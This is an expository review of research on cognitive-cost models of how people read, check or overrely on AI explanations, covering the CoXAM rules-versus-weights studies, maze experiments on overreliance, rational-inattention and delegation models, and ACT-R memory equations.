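# Cognitive-cost models of how people use AI explanations

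## Explanations, the tasks people do with them, and the cost of thinking

Cognitive-cost models of AI explanation are computer models of a person using an explanation of an AI system's output. They describe what the person reads, remembers and works out, and estimate the effort this takes, usually measured in time. From that they predict the person's answer and which shortcut the person will take to reach it. The models belong to research on explainable AI (XAI), but their central idea comes from older psychology research on how people trade effort against accuracy.

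### Two explanations of one wine

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked university students to predict which of two classes an AI would assign a red wine to. The students saw six measurements of the wine, including its alcohol content, sulphates and "vinegar taint" (acetic acid). The screen called the classes Type 1 and Type 2 so that the names did not reveal which was the good wine. The AI was a small neural network that nobody would want to work through by hand, so the screen sometimes showed a simpler stand-in for it.

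One stand-in is a Rules explanation, which is a decision tree. Each node compares one attribute with a threshold, and the reader goes left or right until reaching a label at the bottom. A student with a wine at 13% alcohol saw that this was above the first threshold of 11, then that the vinegar taint was below 0.56, then that the sulphates, at 0.77, were above 0.5. These three comparisons led to the label Type 2 and did not use half of the wine's attributes.

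The other stand-in is a Weights explanation, which lists one factor per attribute. The reader multiplies each attribute's value by its factor, then adds up the products and a constant. A positive total means Type 2 and a negative total means Type 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the factors are 20 for alcohol, −200 for vinegar taint, 100 for sulphates and zero for everything else, and that the constant is −230. A wine with 13% alcohol, a vinegar taint of 0.40 and sulphates of 0.77 then gets 260 − 80 + 77 − 230 = 27. The answer is Type 2 again, but the reader has done three multiplications and a sum with mixed signs to reach it.

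Predicting the AI's output in this way is called forward simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed it as a simplified test of whether people understand an explanation. They also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees a case and the AI's output and says what change to the case would change the output. If f(x) is the AI's output for case x, a forward answer is right when it equals f(x), and a counterfactual answer x′ is right when f(x′) differs from f(x). Neither depends on the wine's true quality. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' network was right about only 85% of the wines, and a student who correctly predicts one of its mistakes has understood the network.

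Bin Rawshan and colleagues let people change only one attribute in the counterfactual task. With the tree above, lowering the sulphates below 0.5 should change the AI's prediction, and one student made that change. With the made-up weights, the person has to work backwards. Dividing the total of 27 by alcohol's factor of 20 gives 1.35, so the alcohol must fall by slightly more than 1.35 percentage points. Either change can fail, because the tree and the weights only approximate the AI.

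Other researchers use "counterfactual simulation" for a slightly different task. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people saw a case that had already been altered and predicted what the AI would do with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same format to language models. A predictor guesses the model's answer to an altered question, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it, so that any improvement comes from the explanation. In the wine task, by contrast, the person has to find the alteration.

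The tree and the factors are the same for every wine, but many popular explanations cover a single case. Feature attribution gives each attribute a signed score for how strongly it counted for or against the output in that case. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods of computing these scores. Feature importance leaves out the direction. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) uses a second cognitive model to test a version that sets every score against the output to zero. An attribution already includes the attribute's value, so someone given attributions only has to add them. In the made-up example, alcohol's factor is 20, but its contribution to this wine's total is 260.

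### Effort against accuracy

Doshi-Velez and Kim suspected that the time available would affect which explanation suits a task. A doctor making a decision at a hospital bedside has little time to read an explanation, whereas a scientist with a large data set may have days. But people also limit their mental effort when they have plenty of time, and psychologists were studying this long before there were AI systems to explain.

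Decision researchers had noticed that the same person will weigh all the information in one choice and use a crude shortcut in the next. A natural account is that people choose a strategy by considering both its chance of finding the best option and the effort it takes. Testing this account requires a measure of effort, which Johnson and Payne's *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (1985) obtained by simulating the strategies on a computer. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) extended the method by breaking each strategy into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counting the steps.

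The most thorough of their ten strategies was weighted adding: multiply every attribute of every option by its importance, add up, and take the option with the highest total. The lexicographic rule looks at the most important attribute and takes whichever option is best on it. Elimination by aspects sets a cutoff on the most important attribute, throws out the options below it, and moves on to the next attribute until one option remains. Payne and colleagues ran each strategy on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions and scored it as follows:

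relative accuracy = (value of the strategy's choice − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

Relative accuracy is scaled so that weighted adding scores 1 when it has time to finish and picking at random scores 0. Where some attributes mattered much more than others, the lexicographic rule reached about 90% relative accuracy with about 40% of the effort. Where the attributes mattered more equally and the set included some plainly inferior options, adding up the values without weights reached 89% with about half the effort. No shortcut did well in every environment. Time limits also changed the ranking. When Payne and colleagues stopped every strategy after 50 steps, weighted adding fell to around 0.2 in one environment because it often ran out of steps before considering all the options. Elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56.

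These figures indicate what a sensible person would do. Payne and colleagues then ran two experiments in which a computer recorded what information people looked at while choosing. People did change strategy with the time pressure and the kind of options, to a significant degree towards the strategies that did best in the simulation. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) argued for this view at book length in *The Adaptive Decision Maker*. The step count is a rough measure, as they acknowledged in the 1986 report, because it assumes that every step takes equal effort, and multiplying two numbers is surely more work than glancing at one. Still, the comparison applies fairly directly to the wine example. Following a Weights explanation to the letter is weighted adding, while following a Rules explanation is closer to elimination by aspects, with one attribute and one cutoff at a time.

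If people ration effort, they may use a tool that makes thinking easier to save effort rather than to think better. Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat tested this with computer-based decision aids, programs that help someone choose among options such as products. Todd (1988), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, describes three experiments in which people thought aloud while choosing. The first two compared choices made with and without an aid. In the second, with ten or twenty options, almost everyone who had the aid used elimination by aspects, while those without it mostly checked each option against a set of minimum requirements. The aid changed how people chose, but they did not process significantly more information.

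That result could mean that people were saving effort, or that the aid was too weak to make thorough comparison practical. For the third experiment, Todd rebuilt the aid to give more help with an additive strategy, which adds up the differences between options, and less help with elimination. There was some evidence that people would use the additive strategy once it took little enough effort, so their choice depended on the effort required and not simply on an aversion to thoroughness. Todd and Benbasat (1991), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*, concluded that one cannot assume people use such aids only to make the best possible decision. Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, again found that people with an aid used no more information than people without one, but the paper's two experiments are probably the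 first two from the thesis and should not count as new evidence.

An explanation is also an aid, and using it also takes effort. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed studies of explanations, mostly from knowledge-based systems, which relied on hand-written expertise and came before today's machine learning. People turned to explanations when something looked wrong, when they wanted to learn, or when they lacked a particular piece of knowledge. But they appeared to leave an explanation unread if getting it took "too much" effort. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended showing explanations automatically where this would not get in the way, or otherwise putting them one click away, and making them specific to the case so that the reader has less to sift through.

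An explanation now usually appears on the screen beside the AI's output, so most of the effort goes into working through it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) applies the cost-benefit argument to that effort. A person can check an AI's output or accept it, and accepting takes no effort. The paper argues that an explanation reduces overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong outputs, only if it reduces the effort of checking enough.

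### What a cognitive model adds

Studies have found conflicting results on whether people are more accurate with rules or with weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite one study in which rules made people more precise with less effort, and a broader one in which weights from LIME helped more. More comparisons of this kind would not explain the conflict, because an accuracy score does not show how people reached their answers.

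Researchers have often modelled users by training a machine-learning system on their decisions. Such a system may predict people's answers well without showing how they reached them. Suppose two people both answer Type 1 where the AI said Type 2. One misremembered a threshold in the tree as 0.56 instead of 0.72, as one of the students did. The other had the weights in view, found that the total was close to zero, and guessed. A system trained only on their answers can't distinguish these errors. In a cognitive model, the first error is a failure of memory and the second comes from noise in weighing the evidence. The difference matters to a designer because leaving the tree on the screen would help the first person but not the second.

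CoXAM, the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model that Bin Rawshan and colleagues built for explanations given as rules or weights, has separate parameters that include a retrieval threshold κ, which sets how accessible a memory must be before the person can recall it; diffusion noise ν, which makes decisions slower and less accurate; and an opportunity cost γ, the value the person places on each second of thinking. A researcher can raise one parameter, hold the others still, and see which strategies perform worse. The model combines the parameters under computational rationality, the assumption that people choose the best behaviour their limited memory, attention and time allow. It shares this idea with the adaptive decision maker and expresses the limits as numbers.

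Large language models are an obvious alternative to cognitive models, since they can play the part of a user. Bin Rawshan and colleagues accept that language models can reproduce people's outward behaviour. But they object that a language model has no explicit component for memory, for example, that a researcher could adjust, and that its written reasoning is not a traceable record of how it reached the answer. They would rather use one inside a cognitive model, to supply background knowledge for choosing strategies.

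Unlike a trained predictor, a cognitive model requires researchers to list the possible strategies in advance. The model cannot detect a strategy missing from the list, and a person who uses one will probably look like a noisy user of another strategy. The results therefore depend heavily on where the list comes from.

### The CoXAM studies

Bin Rawshan and colleagues based their list on a think-aloud study of 24 undergraduates, whose average age was 22. Each student worked with either the wine data or a set of mushrooms that the AI classified by whether they were edible, again under neutral labels. Students used both kinds of explanation in random order. With each kind, they completed ten forward trials and then ten counterfactual trials, answering each trial first without the explanation and then with it. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the results into reasoning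 strategies, which the third reviewed. The researchers did not report accuracy because the experimenters had partly guided the students.

It yielded seven strategies. Three are for forward simulation: approximate calculation, feature attribution and attribute-threshold-attribute traversal. The other four are for counterfactual simulation: inverse calculation, inverse feature attribution, node threshold crossing and the availability heuristic. ("Feature attribution" is here the name of something people do in their heads with a Weights explanation. It is not the LIME or SHAP kind of score, though the idea is related.)

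The second study measured the behaviour of 340 participants, recruited online through Prolific, with a median age of 36. Each received £7 for a session that took 51 minutes on average. They did 40 forward trials and then 40 counterfactual trials on wine or mushroom data with six attributes. One group got Rules, one got Weights, and a Hybrid group got one or the other at random on each trial where an explanation appeared. In all three groups, some trials hid the explanation so that participants had to rely on memory. Each type of explanation came in two sizes. Rules were trees two or three levels deep, and Weights were lists with three or six non-zero factors.

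After each forward trial, participants saw the AI's output. In the counterfactual trials, they moved a slider to change one attribute "just enough" to flip the output, and they got no feedback. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose cases so that the AI gave each label half of the time, which made guessing 50% accurate in the forward task, and so that the explanation agreed with the AI 90% of the time. A counterfactual answer counted as correct only if the AI itself changed its output, so a participant could follow the tree or the weights perfectly and still be wrong.

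A further 300 people, nearly half of those who took it, failed a comprehension test on the screen and the explanations and were excluded. The remaining participants had therefore shown that they knew how to read the explanation, and an ordinary audience would probably do worse. Participants had also practiced predicting the same AI for 40 rounds before they began the counterfactual task, which is more preparation than most users of an explanation will ever have.

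## Whether people check an explanation at all

The participants in the CoXAM studies had to think about the AI because their task was to predict its output. But most people who see an explanation can ignore it and accept the AI's answer, which is already on the screen.

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as a choice among three options. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer (using the explanation if there is one), or accept the answer without checking it. Each option has a subjective utility, which is the benefit the person expects, such as a payment or professional pride, minus the time and mental effort required. People choose the option with the highest utility, though they may not be aware of weighing anything. Accepting the answer takes almost no time or effort, but the person loses the benefit whenever the AI is wrong.

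This account suggests why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed the ingredients, but people would still have had to estimate the calories in each and add them up. Checking the AI took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanations gave people little reason to check. If the account is right, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use.

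### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people. Each person saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of the right one. Some also saw an explanation, the AI's route to that exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the AI and, in most of the studies, made it right on exactly 80% of the mazes. People working alone in pilot tests got 83.5% right, so there was little to gain from always following the AI or always ignoring it. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, which would be 25% for someone picking exits at random.

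In Study 1, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion and half also saw the route highlighted on the maze. Without the highlighting, people overrelied more in 25×25 mazes than in 10×10 ones. The highlighting made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance among the separate half of participants who solved 50×50 mazes. Study 2 added 170 people who got the route in words ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze. They overrelied more than people with the highlighted route, and in an exploratory analysis they did not differ from people with no explanation.

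| Comparison | Maze | Difference in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only minus highlighted route | 10×10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion only minus highlighted route | 25×25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion only minus highlighted route | 50×50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written route minus highlighted route | 25×25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written route minus highlighted route | 50×50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
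| $0.01 bonus minus $0.50 bonus (Study 4) | 50×50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These differences are on the scale of a statistical model rather than in percentage points, so their sign and interval matter more than their size. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlighting would help in the 25×25 mazes too. They suggest that those mazes were not hard enough, which is plausible, but their account gives no way to tell in advance how hard a maze must be for highlighting to help.

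Study 3 tested whether a sufficiently obvious explanation could eliminate overreliance. In one version, the highlighted route stopped at the wall the AI had crossed. In another, it continued past the wall in blue, and nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw it, the study's design gave each of them just three wrong suggestions, and the main comparison groups came from the earlier studies. The blue line also does most of the checking for the person. A program can easily detect that a line crosses a wall, but it can't mark the mistakes in a medical diagnosis unless it has some way to identify them.

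Study 4 varied the bonus for correct answers. The 114 participants earned $0.01 for each 50×50 maze they got right in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

Study 5 used a method called cognitive effort discounting to measure how much people value an explanation. Seventy-six people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits, starting at 50. The method is supposed to lower that offer each time a person accepts it and raise it each time they refuse. After five choices, the gap between the final offer and 100 is how much the person would give up for the explanation. People gave up 17 credits more for a highlighted route in a 25×25 maze than in a 10×10 one (interval 5 to 29), and 19 credits more, or about two cents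 a maze, for a highlighted route than for a written one (10 to 28).

The prices are rough. Under the formula printed in the paper, the offer to someone who took the explanation every time would drop from 50 to 25, rise to 37.5 and end near 33, when it should approach zero. If the experiment used the formula as printed, it understated how much the participants who most wanted the explanation valued it.

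Together, the studies are good evidence that costs and benefits affect overreliance in mazes. It is much less clear whether this extends to ordinary explanations. A highlighted route shows whether the answer is right, but someone can follow every step of a Weights explanation for a wine and still not know whether the AI has judged the wine correctly. An explanation of this kind can be easy to read without making the answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise a similar doubt about SHAP scores. They also found in pilot tests that small changes to the screen, such as adding a progress bar or naming the AI, affected the results.

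### Bias, trust and forced thinking

A rival account attributes overreliance to mental habits. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from dual-process theory, which holds that people often think quickly and automatically and only sometimes analyse a problem slowly. They propose that people rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead develop general rules about when to follow the AI. Other researchers have suggested that an explanation increases trust just by being there, or that it anchors people to the AI's answer.

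On this view, the remedy is to interrupt the quick thinking with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people, for example, wait for the explanation or give their own answer before seeing the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. However, people also followed fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

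Vasconcelos and colleagues think their account can explain this result, since a forcing function may raise the cost of simply accepting the answer. But elsewhere in the paper they suggest that forcing functions work by making the task harder, and in Study 1 people without explanations overrelied more on harder mazes. A cost-benefit account is easy to fit to a result afterwards when nobody has measured the costs.

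Partial explanations are harder to fit into a cost model. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. All of them got a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced overreliance, even though they presumably make an answer harder to check than full ones do. Perhaps people check the answer as they fill in the gap.

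The results of Study 4 are hard to explain by a fixed bias. The mazes were the same size under both bonuses, so a fixed bias should have produced about the same amount of overreliance under each. The two accounts are probably less opposed than they look. A rule such as "follow the AI unless the answer looks odd" saves the effort of deciding each time, so a person might adopt it for cost-benefit reasons and then apply it automatically.

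If effort matters, people who enjoy thinking should check more. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it by questionnaire. The evidence for its effect is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions helped people with a high need for cognition the most. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to change the effect of explanations in 50×50 mazes and found no clear sign of this (0.35, interval −0.76 to 1.49), though they did find an interaction in an exploratory analysis of the 25×25 mazes.

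Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to judge eight loan applications each. Some had no AI, some had an AI without explanations, and the rest had an AI with one of four styles of explanation. People high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .78) or reported mental load (p = .47). Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less as tasks become more complex. Enjoying hard problems in general is also only loosely related to the effort of reading a particular screen, so these null results are weak evidence against the cost-benefit account.

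The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. High confidence multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 3.4 and reduced the mental load people reported. A confidence score is quick to read, and people may have relied on it instead of checking. This was risky because the AI was advertised as 83% accurate but was right on only 63% of the applications in the study.

### Checking what a language model writes

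Text from a language model is usually harder to check than a route through a maze. One answer may contain many claims, and a false claim isn't visibly wrong the way a route that crosses a wall is. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an estimate that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking, more than a user could realistically check.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and 51% said they do so selectively, although people may check less often than they say. One participant said they checked more when an error would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical, which is close to the cost-benefit account. The survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people considered checking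 important but had mixed feelings about the time it takes. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a language model saves time only if prompting it, checking it and fixing its mistakes take less time than the old way of working.

An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to varying how much effort checking takes. Participants saw right and wrong answers from a language model, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. When an explanation contradicted itself, people accepted fewer wrong answers than with a consistent explanation or no explanation.

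This pattern fits the maze results fairly well. A link makes it easier to compare the answer with outside evidence, and a contradiction is a visible flaw, like a route through a wall. A fluent explanation gives the reader more text from the same model, which may not help them check the answer. But the experiment varied whether sources were present, not how much work they took to use, so it can't separate the effect of easier checking from the effect of seeing a link.

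Some evidence about incentives also comes from a related task, judging whether news posts with images are accurate. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) offered some participants $1 for each correct judgement and others $1 for each post they checked with a reverse image search. It reports that incentives improved participants' judgements and their checking.

The effort of checking can also build up over a session. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people eight personal finance decisions, with advice written by a language model. One group got advice on every decision, while the other got none on two of the first six, chosen at random. The researchers measured how often 455 people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups got advice. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own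 financial skill highest, withholding advice raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that may be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people tire of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement, and that gaps between pieces of advice gave them a rest. When the AI always advised, these people accepted its advice less often as the session went on. Bad advice cannot explain this decline, because the advice was always sound. But the researchers had told the second group, whose AI advised only some of the time, that it would advise when its input was likely to help. These participants may have had a higher opinion of the advice for that reason.

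*PA-User* (2026), a model of a simulated user, represents this kind of fatigue as an effort budget E between 0 and 1. Checking an item of difficulty d uses c₀ + c₁d of the budget, and the user cannot check the item if E is below that amount. The budget partly recovers at the end of each session. In such a model, earlier checks may use up the budget, so the person skips a later check that is well worth making.

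### Attention at a price

Economists have a general theory of choices like these, called rational inattention. It assumes that information is available but that paying attention to it is costly, so people buy only as much attention as it is worth to them. The usual way to measure the amount is by how much it reduces uncertainty. If a person thinks one of two answers is right with probability q, their uncertainty is the entropy

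H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

This is about 0.69 when q is one half and falls to zero when the person is certain. Attention costs λ for each unit by which it is expected to reduce entropy. (λ is a price per unit of information, whereas the opportunity cost γ in CoXAM is a price per second.)

Suppose that a right answer pays 1, a wrong answer pays 0, and the person starts with no idea which of two answers is right. If they look until they are q sure, they earn q on average and pay λ(H(0.5) − H(q)). Each small gain in confidence adds the same amount to the expected payoff but costs more than the last. The best place to stop is where the extra payoff equals the extra cost:

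1 = λ ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), which gives q* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1/λ))

The person stops looking when their confidence reaches q*, which is 73% at λ = 1 and 62% at λ = 2. Someone who is already more confident than q* does not look. Someone who starts between 1 − q* and q* looks until they reach one of those limits. Their final accuracy is therefore the same wherever they start in that range, but a more uncertain person spends more effort to get there.

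Suppose a person believes an AI choosing between two answers is right 80% of the time. At λ = 1 they accept its answer unchecked, since 80% is above the 73% limit. At λ = 0.5 the limit is 88%, so they check. If they come to believe the AI is right 90% of the time, they stop checking again. Trust therefore enters the model as the confidence a person has before looking. Only the ratio of λ to the payoff matters, so doubling the payoff has the same effect as halving λ. In this model, the larger bonus in Study 4 and the easier explanation in Study 2 both lower that ratio.

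### How accurate help can add effort and errors

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use this theory to model what happens when a machine gives a person information that takes no mental effort to obtain. In their basic model, a case is either good or bad, and the person must accept or reject it. The machine assesses part of the case without error. A negative result proves that the case is bad, while a positive result makes it more likely to be good but leaves the rest for the person to judge.

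The table applies their formulas to made-up numbers. In this example, 30% of cases are good. The machine gives a negative result in 40% of cases, and half of the rest are good. False positives are bad cases that the person accepts, shown as a share of all cases.

| | λ = 0.5, alone | λ = 0.5, with machine | λ = 2, alone | λ = 2, with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 93% | 70% | 77% |
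| False positives | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Cost of attention | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.036 |

At λ = 2, a person working alone is 70% sure that any given case is bad. This is above their limit of 62%, so they reject every case without checking it. They make no false positives, but they miss every good case. The machine then removes the cases that are certainly bad, and half of the remaining cases are good. These are worth checking, so the person starts checking them and sometimes accepts a bad one. At λ = 0.5, the person was already checking every case, so the machine saves them work.

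Boyacı and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls in this model, but that false positives and effort can both rise. Effort rises when it is hardest to concentrate, for example because of time pressure or multitasking, so a decision aid introduced to relieve busy staff could add to their work. The extra false positives don't lower overall accuracy, which counts all errors equally, but they would matter if accepting a bad case did more damage than rejecting a good one.

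This model assumes that what the machine reports is always correct, so it cannot represent overreliance. *Beyond the Black Box*, a later analysis in the same journal, allows imperfect recommendations and assumes that explanations change how good a person believes the machine is. It finds that a low level of explainability reduces mental effort without affecting accuracy or reliance. A higher level improves accuracy by reducing overreliance, but it increases underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. It can also increase effort for people who are short of time, have a complex task and doubt the machine, and these people need an explanation most.

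Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show that advice can lower decision quality when there are three possible states of the world, but never when there are only two, however many actions the person can choose from. They measure decision quality by the average payoff of the final decision, before subtracting the cost of attention.

In one example, a treatment helps severely ill patients (payoff 3), helps low-risk patients a little (1) and harms patients with a contraindication (−3). These groups make up 10%, 30% and 60% of cases, and withholding treatment has a payoff of 0. Without an AI, the doctor investigates further, treats about 23% of patients and achieves an average payoff of 0.364. Subtracting 0.244 for the effort of investigating leaves 0.120. With an AI that identifies severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients at once. Two in three of the remaining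 patients have the contraindication, so the doctor stops investigating and treats none of them. The average payoff falls by 17.6% to 0.300, because low-risk patients no longer get a treatment that would help them. The doctor is still better off than without the AI, because there is no investigation effort to subtract and 0.300 is more than 0.120.

Chen and colleagues also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions. A person may ignore advice that is hard to interpret and investigate for themselves, but use easier advice without investigating further. These results prove that harm is possible but do not show that it is common. In another of their examples, with four classes of patient, the loss is less than 1%.

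### Handing over the work

In some jobs, people decide whether to give the AI the whole task. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. If the AI succeeds with probability p_a, the worker succeeds with probability p_w, and checking with effort s catches a share φ(s) of the AI's errors, then delegation succeeds with probability

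p_a + (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w

The second term, the contribution of checking, shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the same amount of checking catches a quarter as many errors. A worker may then sensibly stop checking. This can be bad for the employer, who usually loses more from an error than the worker does and does not bear the full burden of the worker's effort.

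The model also predicts that two workers who differ slightly in their ability to catch errors may behave quite differently, one doing everything by hand and the other delegating everything. This prediction depends partly on the assumption that the cost of delegating rises in proportion to how much the worker delegates. When Huang and colleagues let the cost rise faster than that, some workers delegate only part of the time, and behavior changes more gradually with ability.

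Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Success meant matching the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded on 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI, and the AI succeeded on 14 by itself. Using the AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician spent roughly nine-tenths of the assisted time on checking and caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The results differ by only one to three cases, which is too few to test the model, and the inference assumes that the clinician delegated each case to the AI and then checked it.

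None of these economic models describes what checking consists of. In rational inattention, the effort of checking depends on how much uncertainty a person removes, not on how the screen presents the information. The written and highlighted routes in Study 2 contained the same steps through the same mazes, yet people with the written route accepted more wrong suggestions. A higher λ for the written route would fit this result, but the theory can't be used to predict how much higher it should be. That prediction requires a model that breaks checking down into what the person reads, remembers and calculates.

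## Recalling an explanation: activation, noise and the retrieval threshold

CoXAM takes its account of memory from ACT-R, a long-standing theory of cognition that researchers run as a computer program. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) divides the mind into modules for functions such as vision and keeping track of goals. The module for facts, declarative memory, holds small records called chunks, such as "3 + 4 = 7" or "alcohol's factor is 20", and a person can retrieve only one at a time. Each chunk has an activation, a number that rises when the person uses the chunk and falls as time passes. A person is more likely to recall a chunk with a high activation, and recalls it faster.

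### Why forgetting slows down

People forget quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Hermann Ebbinghaus (1885) measured this by relearning lists of nonsense syllables after delays from 20 minutes to 31 days and recording how much work he saved compared with learning them from scratch. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) showed that a power law fits his results well. The common guess of exponential decay, in which a memory loses the same fraction of its remaining strength every hour, fits them badly. Under a power law, the strength of a memory after time t is proportional to t^(−d), so it loses the same fraction each time its age doubles, whether the doubling takes an hour or a month.

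Anderson and Schooler's explanation starts from the fact that people cannot keep every memory equally available, so the memories they are most likely to need should be the easiest to retrieve. They therefore measured how quickly information goes out of use in three records of everyday life: two years of *New York Times* headlines, speech to children, and almost five years of Anderson's incoming email. For the headlines, they recorded when a word had appeared over 100 days and whether it appeared on day 101. The odds that it did fell as a power law of the time since its last appearance, with an exponent of 0.73. The exponents for speech and email were 0.77 and 0.83.

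Differences between words help explain the pattern. A word that has been missing from the headlines for fifty days is probably rare, so one more day without it hardly changes the odds of it appearing. Ebbinghaus's exponent was much smaller, at 0.126, but Anderson and Schooler argue only that the curves have the same form. They believe the environment gave memory this form, but concede that someone could still call the match a coincidence.

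In ACT-R, the activation of a chunk tracks the logarithm of the odds that the person will need it. The decay exponent is 0.5 by default, a value that has worked in a wide range of applications.

### From activation to recall

CoXAM uses a short version of ACT-R's activation equation:

A = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + … + tₙ^(−0.5)) − m + ε

The values t₁ to tₙ are the times in seconds since each past use of the chunk. Reading a factor on the screen and recalling it both count as uses. Because of the square root, a use that is four times as old counts half as much. The penalty m is the number of details in which the chunk doesn't match the cue, which is what the person is trying to remember. The term ε is random noise from a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero whose width depends on a scale s. The person recalls the chunk with the highest activation if that activation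 exceeds the retrieval threshold κ. Otherwise, the person recalls nothing.

The noise means that recall is a matter of probability. Let A now stand for the activation before the noise. Recall succeeds when A + ε is above κ, or in other words when ε is above κ − A. A logistic variable exceeds a value x with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(x/s)), so

P(recall) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((κ − A)/s))

This is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where the activation equals the threshold. Less noise (a smaller s) makes the curve steeper, and with no noise it would be a step. Anderson and colleagues typically set s at about 0.4. They have found no standard value for the threshold, which varies substantially between models.

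Suppose s is 0.3 and a student read alcohol's factor 10, 30 and 60 seconds ago. The three readings contribute 0.316, 0.183 and 0.129. Their sum is 0.628, whose logarithm is −0.47. The table compares this factor with two others for students with retrieval thresholds of −1 and −0.5.

| Past uses of the factor | Activation | Recall at κ = −1 | Recall at κ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 and 60 seconds ago | −0.47 | 86% | 53% |
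| The same three uses, one minute later | −1.15 | 38% | 10% |
| Once, 60 seconds ago | −2.05 | 3% | under 1% |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants spent roughly half a minute on each trial, so a few trials without the explanation could noticeably weaken the memory of someone who had seen it only a few times. Each successful recall also refreshes the memory, so a person who can still recall a factor is likely to keep remembering it. Someone who has forgotten the factor can't relearn it until the explanation appears again.

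The penalty m lets the model account for people recalling the wrong thing. One student in the think-aloud study remembered a tree that tested alcohol twice, with a cutoff of 11 at the top and 9.8 further down. If a person is trying to remember the lower cutoff, the chunk for the upper one matches on the attribute but not on the position in the tree, so it loses one point of activation, which is equivalent to dividing its summed uses by about 2.7. If the person has used the upper cutoff more than about 2.7 times as much as the lower one, by that measure, they will usually recall the upper cutoff instead.

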